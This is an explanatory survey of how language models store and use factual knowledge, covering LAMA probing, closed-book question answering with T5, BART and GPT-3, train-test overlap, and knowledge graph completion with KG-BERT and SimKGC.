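# Language models as implicit knowledge sources in question answering, knowledge graph completion and ontology alignment

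## What it means to use a language model's knowledge implicitly

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. During pretraining, before it is applied to a particular task, it learns to predict words in a very large body of text and picks up facts as well as grammar. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3 completes "Alan Turing was born in" with "London" without access to an encyclopedia. Researchers call such facts parametric knowledge because the model can use them from its parameters, or weights, alone.

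Using a language model's knowledge implicitly means relying on the knowledge stored in its weights to perform a task, without first writing the facts out as a list or database. A system may answer a question, fill a gap in a database or match the vocabularies of two hospitals this way, without anyone seeing the facts behind the result. This saves a lot of work, but it also makes success hard to interpret, because a right answer can come from something other than a fact in the weights.

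### The tasks and how researchers score them

Most of the tasks involve a knowledge graph, a set of facts written as triples. A triple has a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as in (Alan Turing, born in, London). Wikidata, a volunteer-edited sister project of Wikipedia, is a well-known knowledge graph. Many authors write "knowledge base" instead of "knowledge graph", and Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, treat the two terms as interchangeable.

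An ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations for a domain. The classes usually form a hierarchy, in which "mathematician" might be a subclass of "scientist", and "scientist" of "person". An entity's types are the classes it belongs to. Two organisations that build ontologies separately will give different names to the same things. Ontology alignment is the task of finding which classes or relations correspond.

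| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | "Where was Alan Turing born?" | London |
| Completing a triple | (Alan Turing, born in, ?) | London |
| Typing an entity | "Alan Turing was born in London", with "London" marked | city |
| Matching two classes | "heart attack" in one medical ontology, "myocardial infarction" in another | same class |
| Recommending an item | A viewer liked *A Beautiful Mind* and *The Theory of Everything* | *The Imitation Game* |

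Question answering is usually scored by exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer, generally after a script removes differences in case and punctuation. The measure is strict, so "Greater London" would count as wrong if the reference answer were "London".

Alignment and typing call for a different score, because the output is a set. Suppose the reference alignment for two ontologies, the list of correspondences that counts as correct, has 10 entries. A system proposes 8 correspondences, and 6 of them are on the list. Its precision, the share of its proposals that are right, is 6/8 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the correct entries that it found, is 6/10 = 0.60. The F-score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives about 0.67. A system that proposes only a handful of safe matches gets high precision and low recall, one that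 proposes nearly everything gets the reverse, and both end up with a poor F-score. ("Recall" also has a second sense in this field, that of producing a stored fact on request.)

### From predicting words to performing tasks

Two training objectives account for most language models. In causal language modelling, the objective of the GPT family, the network reads from left to right and predicts each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the separate predictions:

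p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The network condenses the tokens before each position into a vector, and a final layer turns that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Google's BERT is trained by masked language modelling, in which the training software hides some tokens at random and the network predicts them from the tokens on both sides. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also describes a hybrid approach, used for Google's T5, in which one half of the network reads the text with its gaps and the other half writes the missing text.

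Neither objective explicitly refers to facts, but training adjusts the weights to make the right word more probable. In "Dante was born in ___", grammar and general sense only narrow the choice to places and dates. To predict the word more accurately, the model needs weights that associate "Dante" with "Florence".

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this process in small networks trained on invented biographies. The networks first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their error then stopped falling for a while, at the lowest level possible from those frequencies alone. The networks began to link particular names with particular attributes only after this plateau, which lasted longer when the data contained more people. Zucchet and colleagues trace the delay to the attention layers, which move information between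 positions in the text and were still forming the circuit for recall. In the finished circuit, an early layer gathers the pieces of a name, middle layers use the result as a key to look up attributes, and a late attention layer selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's recall of facts depends on names. It compares matched pairs of models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on the same text with placeholders for people, places and other named things. Without a supporting passage, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text scored 40.3% on a fill-in-the-blank test of facts, and its counterpart scored 3.8%. Part of that gap follows from the design, because the procedure also puts placeholders in the test queries, and these don't identify who or what a query is about.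 The counterpart did slightly better than the ordinary model when given a relevant passage, so it had not simply failed to learn language.

One of two common ways to use the facts stored in a model's weights is fine-tuning, which continues the training on examples of one task, such as a few thousand questions with their answers. This changes the weights, and the model learns the format of the task and the kind of answer it requires. The test questions cover different facts from the examples, so the model should have to rely on facts it learned in pretraining. T5 was fine-tuned this way to answer trivia questions without consulting documents.

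Fine-tuning seems better at helping a model retrieve facts it already stores than at teaching it new ones. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, tested five Llama models on closed-book question answering, where the model receives only the question. Models fine-tuned on 1,920 samples did up to 14% worse than models fine-tuned on 240. If the samples were the main source of the facts, more of them should have helped. In the biography experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged the network's stored knowledge of the old ones.

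Implicit use also depends on the pretraining text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that if this text gives each person's facts in only one wording, a network can reproduce a biography word for word and still fail to answer questions about it, however it is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning can therefore draw on only part of what a network has memorised.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user gives the model an instruction, a sentence to complete or a few worked examples, and reads the answer from its output. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the user judges a film review by appending "It is ___" and comparing the probabilities of "good" and "bad". Safavi and Koutra describe similar systems for triples, which turn each candidate into a sentence, combine the probabilities of its tokens into a score and keep the candidate with the highest score. Small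 changes in wording can change these scores, which is a persistent problem with prompting.

### Explicit extraction, from LAMA to whole databases

The idea of treating a language model as a store of facts comes largely from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). They built LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a set of cloze tests, which are sentences with a blank to fill. For each relation they wrote a template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", filled in the subject [S], and had the model rank some 21,000 candidate words for the blank [O] without any fine-tuning. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank correctly. Their main score was precision at one, the share of blanks for which the model ranked the right word first.

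The larger version of BERT scored 32.3% on 34,039 Wikidata facts covering 41 relations. A conventional system scored 33.8% when it extracted triples from sentences known to contain the facts and had generous help in identifying the entities. BERT scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", 24.3% on many-to-many relations, and 1.4% on dates of birth in a separate collection.

These numbers made the idea famous, but they should be compared with a baseline. Always guessing the most frequent answer for each relation in the test data would score 22.0% on the same Wikidata facts. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) then introduced a second test with the same relations, in which every answer was equally common.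 BERT's precision fell from 30.36% to 16.47%. Its predictions had hardly adapted to the new test. For the average relation, its five most frequent predictions covered 52% of the blanks, though the five most common correct answers covered under 8%.

Explicit extraction has since grown from filling single blanks to building whole databases. The model writes triples about one seed entity, a further prompt picks out the named entities among the tail entities, and the model writes triples about each of these in the next round. According to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), the first large run of this kind used GPT-4o-mini with the engineer Vannevar Bush as its seed and produced 101 million triples in 27 hours for $3,500.

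Early versions confused things that share a name. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) added a step that separates Munich the city from *Munich* the film and merges New York City with the Big Apple. Its database holds 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, and human checkers judged 94.5% of a sample of 200 triples to be true. *Epistemic Twins* (2026) proposes using such databases to audit models, because they can reveal facts and errors that nobody thought to ask about.

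High precision in a sample doesn't show how much the extraction missed. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026), whose *GPTKB Studio* lets anyone run the procedure, call the result a lower bound on the knowledge in a model, because the output depends on the wording of the prompt. Implicit use may therefore draw on knowledge that extraction misses. In the LAMA tests, BERT ranked the right word first about a third of the time, but in its top ten in around 60% of cases and in its top hundred in 80%. Even when the right word isn't first, its ranking is a weak signal that a fine-tuned system could use.

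### Where a right answer can come from

When a fine-tuned model completes (Alan Turing, born in, ?) with "London", calling this implicit use of knowledge assumes that some pretraining text connected Turing with London and that the weights kept the connection. Studies with known or controlled pretraining data can test this assumption by comparing facts that were in the data with facts that were not. *NanoKnow* (2026), for example, uses a family of small models whose entire pretraining corpus is searchable. But a wrong answer does not reliably show that a model failed to store the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which separates storage from recall, attributes most factual failures of leading models to recall.

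The answer may also come from the input. Systems for completing knowledge graphs often supply a description of the entity, and a description of Turing could well mention London. A name alone can allow a good guess, as an Italian-sounding name suggests an Italian birthplace. Cao and colleagues put a relevant passage before BERT's queries and found that performance improved mainly when the passage contained the answer or let the model reconstruct it. Experiments that remove or replace names and descriptions show how much of a score depends on them.

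A model can learn to guess the right answer from fine-tuning data that doesn't contain the fact. If most British people in the training examples were born in London, "London" is a sensible guess for any British head entity. Researchers can control for this by training a network without pretraining on the same examples, or by separately scoring the test answers that never appear in the examples. Searching for the best-scoring prompt can cause a similar problem, even though the model's weights don't change. For the relation "work location", Cao and colleagues report a precision of 11.01% with the template "x used to work in y" and 40.25% with "x was born in y". The second template is about birthplace rather than workplace, but it scores higher because it leads the model to favour answers that happen to match those in the test set.

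Leakage is another problem, because benchmarks are on the web and the pretraining corpus may have included the test questions with their answers, or the reference alignment itself. Researchers check for leakage by searching the corpus for test items, if the corpus is open, or by writing new items after the model's training has ended. A search can miss leaked items. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a filter for a given question would let through a close paraphrase or a French version of it, which is why they used invented people in their experiments.

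Leakage matters more in ontology alignment than in trivia question answering, because a model that has seen a reference alignment may be no better at matching new ontologies, while a model that has seen a trivia question with its answer at least has the fact. Safavi and Koutra observe that studies reach different conclusions because each sets its own standard for what a pretrained model should "know", including how much the test data may overlap with the pretraining corpus.

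### Replacing a knowledge base or helping to build one

Petroni and colleagues thought that language models trained on ever larger corpora might become an alternative to databases that software extracts from text. Two years later, Razniewski and colleagues took the opposite view. They granted that a model has wider coverage. GPT-3, for example, could name several of Alan Turing's colleagues, a relation that the major knowledge bases lack. But it also completed "Alan Turing and his wife" with his mother's name, although Wikidata records that he had no spouse. It gave his place of death as "Warrington" instead of Wilmslow, with no source for the error and no way to correct it.

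They instead used the model to check new triples. Before a curator adds a triple such as (Leonardo da Vinci, has won, Turing Award), a program checks whether the model gives it a high probability, and rejects it if not. This check is useful because the model learned from books, news and encyclopedias, so it is independent of the graph. Older completion methods learn from the graph itself and so inherit its gaps.

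The mistakes about Turing came from a 2020 model and are weak evidence about current ones. The objections about sources and corrections have held up better because they do not depend on accuracy. Razniewski's own later work on extracting knowledge from models has weakened another objection, that nobody can list what a model contains. Closed-book question answering still uses the model in place of a database, so every error reaches the user. In graph completion, typing and alignment, a curator or a program can reject the model's suggestions, so a model that makes a fair number of errors may still be useful.

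## Fine-tuning experiments on answering questions without documents

Until 2020, systems that answered factual questions almost always had a text to work from. In reading comprehension, the system receives a passage that contains the answer. In open-domain question answering, it first has to find the passage, usually by searching Wikipedia. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, removed the text. They called the task closed-book question answering, after exams in which students can use only what they have memorised.

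The LAMA tests had already shown that BERT could fill in single missing words. Roberts and colleagues wanted to know whether such knowledge was useful in practice, so they tested Google's T5 on questions from search engines and quizzes and compared it with systems that look up information.

### Training T5 to answer from its weights

T5 learned its facts by filling gaps in web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes the procedure. Software removes 15% of the tokens in a text and replaces each unbroken run, or span, of removed tokens with one marker. The model then has to write the missing spans. A text of 500 tokens with 25 gaps loses 75 tokens, an average of three per gap. In an example from Roberts and colleagues, the input is "President Franklin ___ born ___ January 1882". The model can supply "was" and "in" from grammar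 alone, but it needs factual knowledge to supply "D. Roosevelt".

The researchers fine-tuned T5 to write the reference answer as plain text when given a question with a short prefix naming the task. They ignored the documents that came with the datasets. Accuracy on held-out questions usually stopped rising after a few hundred of the 20,000 training steps.

The experiments used three datasets. Natural Questions consists of Google searches whose answers annotators found in Wikipedia. WebQuestions also comes from search queries, with answers from Freebase, a large knowledge graph. TriviaQA comes from quiz websites. Natural Questions and TriviaQA each have about 79,000 training questions, and WebQuestions has under 4,000. The scores below are exact-match percentages.

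| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA (test set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B with salient span masking | 11 billion | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

Making the model 50 times larger added 21 points on TriviaQA but fewer than 7 on Natural Questions. *NanoKnow*, a newer paper, reports that closed-book accuracy on Natural Questions also rises with size among small open models. These gains would be expected if larger networks store more facts, but larger networks can also memorise more of their fine-tuning questions, which turned out to affect accuracy.

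The original T5 had seen some labelled data during pretraining, including reading-comprehension questions, though none from these three datasets. Roberts and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with T5.1.1, a later version pretrained only on unlabelled text. The largest model scored 32.8 on Natural Questions and 52.5 on the TriviaQA test set, so the ability to answer questions without documents had not come from the labelled data.

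The last row of the table shows the effect of salient span masking, a way of choosing the gaps that hides only names and dates. Random gaps often fall on words that anyone could guess from the sentence. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method for a model that searches Wikipedia. One program tags named entities such as "United Kingdom", a search pattern finds dates such as "July 1969", and the training software hides one of them in each sentence. With this method, the model scored 38.2 on the Natural Questions development set, against 35.3 with random spans and 32.3 with random single tokens.

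Roberts and colleagues continued T5's pretraining for 100,000 steps on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates removed, then fine-tuned it as before. This raised scores by about 2 points on Natural Questions and 10 on TriviaQA. Training on the same sentences with random gaps brought no significant improvement. The gains therefore came from practice at producing names and dates, not from the extra Wikipedia text.

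Two of the researchers' attempts failed. Further pretraining on whole Wikipedia articles with random gaps had almost no effect, perhaps because T5's web corpus already contained many of those articles. Pretraining from scratch on Wikipedia alone gave much worse results, even though every answer in Natural Questions appears there. The researchers suspected that Wikipedia was too small and that the model had overfitted to it.

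### Comparison with systems that search

A retrieval system finds passages that look relevant to the question, and a second network reads them and produces the answer. The strongest retrieval system in the comparison by Roberts and colleagues, Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), scored 41.5 on Natural Questions, 42.4 on WebQuestions and 57.9 on the TriviaQA development set. The best closed-book model, the largest T5.1.1 with salient span masking, scored 35.2, 42.8 and 51.9, slightly ahead of DPR on WebQuestions and about 6 points behind on the other two. On Natural Questions it still beat every 2019 retrieval system in the comparison, the best of which scored 33.3.

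That was a surprisingly good result for a model without access to documents, but it took a very large network. The *REALM* system of Guu and colleagues scored 40.4 on Natural Questions with 330 million parameters, a thirtieth as many as T5-11B, but it had to store and search an index of 13 million passages. A closed-book model saves computation when it answers because it needs no index and processes no long documents. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that T5 gives no indication of where an answer came from and makes up realistic-looking answers when it is uncertain.

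### The answers marked wrong

Exact-match scoring puts models that write their answers freely at a disadvantage. A retrieval system often copies its answer from the Wikipedia article the annotators used, while T5 may word the same answer differently. Roberts and colleagues therefore read 150 of T5's answers to Natural Questions that the automatic scoring had marked wrong.

Of the 150 T5 answers marked wrong, only 93 (62%) were truly wrong. Another 20 were right but worded differently from the reference answer. Asked who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black*, T5 gave Kate Mulgrew's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew. Another 20 were correct but missing from the reference list. The list had only "Florida" for the place from which the US launches space shuttles, and T5 had named a launch complex at the Kennedy Space Center. The remaining 17 questions, such as who is the secretary of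 state for Northern Ireland, had no definite answer without a date or a particular article.

Correcting for right answers marked wrong and for unanswerable questions raised the estimate of T5's accuracy to 57.8%. Out of every 100 questions, the automatic scoring marked about 36 right and 64 wrong. If the sample of 150 was typical, about 17 of the 64 were actually right and 7 were unanswerable, which leaves 53 right out of 93, or roughly 57%.

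The corrected figure isn't comparable to DPR's 41.5, because nobody had checked the DPR answers marked wrong in the same way. Roberts and colleagues expected retrieval systems to gain from such a check too, though less. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) later found the same problem on a larger scale. On part of Natural Questions, human graders judged that more than half of the answers that didn't match the reference were equivalent to it, and their grading raised the score of InstructGPT, a descendant of GPT-3, by nearly 60%.

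### Repeated questions in the test sets

Exact match made T5 look worse than it was, but the main objection to the experiment is that the scores overstate the model's stored knowledge. They measure that knowledge only if the test questions cover different facts from the fine-tuning questions, and for a large part of the three datasets they don't.

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, took 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets. For each question, annotators looked through up to 50 training questions with a similar answer. They found a paraphrase with the same answer for 32.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. The dataset builders had split the questions at random, so no question appeared word for word in both the training and test sets, but "who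 played pink in pink floyd the wall" was in the test set and "who played pink in the movie the wall" was in the training set. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two.

Even new questions often had an answer that appeared in the training data. Depending on the dataset, 58% to 72% of test questions had the same answer as some training question.

Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on each kind of question. They included T5, DPR, two newer retrieval systems called Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) and Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), and a closed-book version of BART, a smaller network from Facebook with the same two-part design as T5. They also built a system that returns the answer to the most similar training question, and so has almost no ability to generalise. The table gives exact-match percentages on Natural Questions.

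| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B with salient span masking | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| Most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

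(T5's total is higher here than in the first table because this version's fine-tuning data included the development questions.)

Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the test set, and T5 got 77.2% of them right, which accounts for about 25 of its 36.6 points. For FiD, they account for about 23 of 51.4 points. Every system benefited from repetition, but the closed-book models depended on it much more. BART did no better than the system that copies the answer to the most similar training question, and on TriviaQA it did worse, with 26.7 against 28.9.

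The copying system also gives a rough measure of how well a model can do with the fine-tuning data alone. It scored 7.0 on new questions with familiar answers, compared with 22.2 for T5. It couldn't score on questions with new answers, where T5 scored 9.4. T5 was therefore using facts from pretraining, but far fewer than its overall score suggests. BART scored only 0.8 on new answers, which is hardly evidence that it did the same.

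There are two reasons to doubt that the 9.4 reflects T5's real level of knowledge. First, common answers, such as countries and small numbers, nearly always appear somewhere in the training set, so the questions with new answers are harder than average. Even FiD, which can retrieve text from Wikipedia, dropped to 34.5 on them. Second, the gap between systems with and without documents disappears on WebQuestions, where T5 scored 22.0 on new answers, RAG 21.1 and DPR 22.2. Most of the questions in WebQuestions are about well-known things, and a model is probably most likely to have stored facts about these.

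*Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared new questions that recombine the training set's names and phrasings with new questions about an entity the training set never mentions. On Natural Questions, T5 scored 17.5 on the recombined questions and 12.6 on those with a new entity. FiD did better on the questions with a new entity, scoring 47.7 compared with 40.0 on the recombined ones. FiD can often retrieve a good passage about an unfamiliar name, while T5 has only what it retained from pretraining.

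Liu and colleagues also found that 63.2% of T5's answers to the recombined questions, and 53.3% of its answers to questions with new entities, were answers from the training set. They concluded that T5 was often borrowing the answer to a superficially similar training question. That is plausible, but some overlap would be expected even if T5 answered correctly, since by Lewis and colleagues' figures about 46% of the correct answers to unrepeated questions also occur in the training set.

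### Whether BART could use what it had memorised

A model that fails on new questions may never have stored the relevant fact, or may have stored it but been unable to use it. Splitting the test set doesn't show which explanation is right. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) tried to separate the two by controlling the text BART was trained on, in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*

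SQuAD is a reading-comprehension dataset in which every question belongs to a Wikipedia passage. Only about 1% of its test questions repeat a training question. BART, fine-tuned on questions and answers alone, scored 23.0% on Natural Questions, 24.9% on TriviaQA, 30.0% on WebQuestions and 1.5% on SQuAD. On WebQuestions, 604 of BART's 609 correct answers were also answers in the training set, and BART combined words from training answers and the question to produce the other five.

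In the main experiment, the researchers first trained BART to restore randomly hidden tokens in a set of passages. They then tested recitation by hiding the answers to the SQuAD questions inside the passages and having BART restore them. They counted an answer only if BART also got the words after it right, up to ten tokens. Finally, they fine-tuned BART on questions about some of the passages and tested it on questions about the others, which it had also seen in the first step. People judged the answers, so differences in wording were not a problem.

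| Passages studied | Recited before question training | Test questions answered | Answered without studying the passages | Recited after question training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.3% | 30.0% of 10 | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| 160 | 72.6% | 6.5% of 93 | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| 547 | 66.3% | 6.9% of 306 | 4.9% | 2.4% |

The first row is based on only ten questions, so it means little. After training on 547 passages, BART could restore two thirds of the answers that had been removed from them, but it answered only 6.9% of the questions, 2 percentage points more than a BART that had not been trained on the passages.

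BART also retained less of the passages as their number grew. Its recitation score fell to 34.3% when it was trained on 1,094 passages and to 3.9% with 6,020. After training on all 20,279 passages it scored 2.7%, barely above the 2.2% it scored before any training on them.

Training on questions also badly damaged recitation, as the last column shows. The training may have overwritten the facts, or it may have shifted BART towards short answers so that it no longer restored passages properly. Wang and colleagues tried adding tags to mark each input as a passage or a question. With the tags, recitation after question training rose from 10.9% to 51.4% for the 160 passages, and from 2.4% to 16.2% for the 547. At least some of the loss was therefore due to avoidable interference between the two tasks.

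A second remedy was to make BART write out the relevant passage before giving its answer. When asked how people abbreviate "Southern California", BART with plain fine-tuning answered "Southern California". With the new method, it first wrote a sentence containing "often abbreviated SoCal" and then gave the right answer. The share of questions it answered correctly rose from 6.5% to 20.4% for the 160 passages and from 6.9% to 11.8% for the 547. Some of the facts were already stored in BART's weights, but it had to recall their context to retrieve them.

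BART was a fairly small model even then, and its 1.5% on SQuAD is weak evidence about language models in general. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, the models trained on ordinary text scored between 11.2% and 39.7% on SQuAD without the passages, and the smallest has only 135 million parameters.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) still found a gap between memorising a passage and answering questions about it, in a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model answered 32.7% of the SQuAD questions correctly before training on the passages, and 33.5% after training on the relevant passage. When it also trained on a list of implications it had generated from the passage, it reached 39.7%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward lists that led to better answers, which raised the score to 47.0%. With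 200 passages at once, training on the passages alone gave 32.2%, slightly below the score before training, and the full method gave 43.8%.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies suggest that BART failed partly because it was trained on only one wording of each passage. This probably contributed as much to its failure as any general inability to use stored knowledge. Researchers still use the design, for instance in *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), where a model learns SQuAD passages one after another.

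### GPT-3 and closed-book answers without fine-tuning

Before the BART study, OpenAI had shown that a large enough model could answer questions without fine-tuning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and tested it on the same three datasets using prompts with no worked examples, one example or a few dozen (64 for Natural Questions).

| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
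|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 14.6 | 14.4 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3, one example | 23.0 | 25.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-3, a few dozen examples | 29.9 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
| T5-11B with salient span masking, fine-tuned | 36.6 | 44.7 | 60.5 |
| RAG, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 44.5 | 45.5 | 68.0 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned T5 without seeing any examples, and with a few dozen it beat RAG, which could search Wikipedia. It scored lower than both on the other two datasets. Model size mattered here as well. The smallest of the eight GPT-3 models, with 125 million parameters, scored 1.7 on Natural Questions, also with a few dozen examples.

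The examples helped most on WebQuestions, where they nearly tripled the score. A few dozen questions can't supply the answers to 2,000 others, so GPT-3 must have mostly learned the dataset's answer style from them. T5 could learn the same thing from fine-tuning. Some of the benefit of fine-tuning is therefore harmless, because it only teaches the model how to phrase information it already stores.

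These results largely answer the objection about repeated questions for GPT-3, but the objection still applies to T5. A prompt with 64 examples cannot contain paraphrases of a third of the test set, so GPT-3's score of 71.2 on TriviaQA must come from its weights. Based on the figures from Lewis and colleagues, T5 correctly answered about 15% of the unrepeated questions in Natural Questions. GPT-3 correctly answered 29.9% of the whole test set with almost no help from repetition. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, since questions that people ask repeatedly may be easier, but they suggest that GPT-3 stored considerably more knowledge than T5 despite its lower overall score.

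GPT-3's pretraining text could still have contained the test questions, a possibility that Wang and colleagues raised for TriviaQA. But GPT-3's score hardly changed when OpenAI left out the questions that shared a long run of words with that text.

Newer models can answer most of the questions in these datasets. Human graders in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) accepted about 80% of GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions and 86% on TriviaQA. Researchers now use harder questions, such as those from SimpleQA Verified in *Thinking to Recall* (2026) or those about obscure facts in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026). Training methods have also changed. Roberts and colleagues trained T5 only on the answers, whereas *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the reasoning a model writes before answering.

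## Knowledge graph completion with fine-tuned language models

Every large knowledge graph lacks some true facts, and completion systems try to supply them. A pretrained language model seems well suited to this because it may have seen a missing fact in its training text. However, its success is even harder to interpret than in closed-book question answering, where overlap between T5's fine-tuning questions and the test questions inflated its score. A completion model is fine-tuned on the rest of the graph and is meant to infer new facts from it, so a right answer can come from the graph, from the entity descriptions that many systems supply, or from pretraining.

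### Link prediction and its scores

The usual test is link prediction. Researchers hold back some triples, train a system on the others, and turn each held-back triple into two queries. (Alan Turing, born in, London) becomes (Alan Turing, born in, ?) and (?, born in, London). For each query, the system scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer and sorts the entities by score. The position of the correct entity is its rank.

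Some queries have several right answers. Suppose the held-out triple gives logic as Turing's field of work, while the training triples list mathematics. A system that ranks mathematics first and logic second hasn't made a mistake. The standard procedure, filtered ranking, therefore removes all other answers listed in the training, validation or test triples before computing the rank of the held-out answer.

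Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank of the correct answer over all queries. Hits@k is the share of queries for which the correct answer is in the top k. If a system places the correct answers to three queries at ranks 1, 4 and 20, its MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.433. Its Hits@1 is one third and its Hits@10 is two thirds. Some papers also report the mean rank, here 8.3, which depends heavily on the worst ranks. If the third answer fell from rank 20 to rank 2,000, the mean rank would rise to 668, while the MRR would only drop to 0.417.

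Three datasets dominate the experiments. The table gives their sizes as Wang, Zhao and colleagues list them in *SimKGC* (2022).

| Dataset | Source | Entities | Relations | Training triples | Test triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | WordNet | 40,943 | 11 | 86,835 | 3,134 |
| FB15k-237 | Freebase | 14,541 | 237 | 272,115 | 20,466 |
| Wikidata5M | Wikidata | 4,594,485 | 822 | 20,614,279 | 5,163 |

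WordNet is a dictionary-like database that links word meanings, such as "banknote" to its hypernym (broader term) "money". *Pre-training and Diagnosing Knowledge Base Completion Models* (Kocijan, Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2024) describes FB15k-237 as covering geography, sports and celebrities. Both are repaired versions of older datasets. In the older Freebase set, a system could infer almost 81% of the test triples from another triple that directly linked the same two entities, often the same fact stated in reverse. The repaired versions leave out such inverse relations.

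### Embedding models, which read no text

The older completion methods serve as a control because they use only the structure of the graph. An embedding model gives each entity and relation a vector, a list of numbers that starts out random, and training adjusts the vectors until true triples score higher than triples with a randomly substituted entity. TransE treats a relation as a step from one entity to another and scores a triple (h, r, t) as −‖h + r − t‖, so the best tail for (Alan Turing, born in, ?) is the entity nearest to the point "Turing plus born in". The step for "mother" followed by the step for "husband" should lead to the father. Marriage is a problem for TransE because a step that leads from each spouse to the other must have length zero. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) solved this by using complex numbers and treating a relation as a rotation, with the score −‖h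 ∘ r − t‖, where ∘ multiplies the vectors element by element. Marriage can then be a half turn, which leads from either spouse to the other.

Models that learn only from a knowledge graph's triples do not use entity names, so replacing "London" with "entity 4711" would not change their predictions. They infer any correct answers from the other triples.

### KG-BERT

*KG-BERT* (Yao, Mao and Luo, 2019) turned a triple into text and fine-tuned BERT to estimate the probability that the triple was true. The input consists of the head entity, the relation and the tail entity, with a marker at the start and another between the parts. The relation is given by name, and each entity by name or description. For the triple that links a twenty-dollar bill to its hypernym, the input contains "a United States bill worth 20 dollars", "hypernym" and "a piece of paper money". BERT's attention layers compare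 every word with every other, and a new final layer turns the vector at the opening marker into the probability. For each true triple, Yao, Mao and Luo made five false ones by substituting random entities.

KG-BERT correctly classified 93.5% of triples as true or false on WN11, another WordNet dataset, compared with 88.9% for the best embedding model. Its link prediction results on WN18RR were mixed. The mean rank of the correct entity was 97, compared with 3,340 for RotatE, but Hits@10 was 52.4%, slightly below RotatE's 57.1%, and Hits@1 was only 4.1%, compared with 42.8%. KG-BERT usually found entities close in meaning to the correct one but rarely ranked the correct one first. *KGLM* (2022) attributes this to ambiguous entities and to the lack of training on the graph's structure.

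The design is also very slow, because BERT must process the whole triple again for every candidate. Evaluation on WN18RR takes about 257 million passes through the network, since there are 3,134 test triples, two queries per triple and 40,943 candidates per query. *Knowledge Base Completion Meets Transfer Learning* (Kocijan and Lukasiewicz, 2021) cites a note in KG-BERT's code repository that an evaluation on FB15k-237 takes over a month. The embedding models in the paper's comparison needed a few minutes at most.

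### SimKGC

Wang and colleagues use two copies of BERT. One encodes the head entity's description and the relation as a query vector, and the other encodes a candidate tail entity's description as a candidate vector. The score φ(h, r, t) is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Because the candidate vectors don't depend on the query, the system computes each one once and reuses it. Evaluation on WN18RR then takes about 47,000 passes through BERT instead of 257 million. For Wikidata5M, the researchers computed all the candidate vectors in 40 minutes and estimated that KG-BERT would need 3,000 hours.

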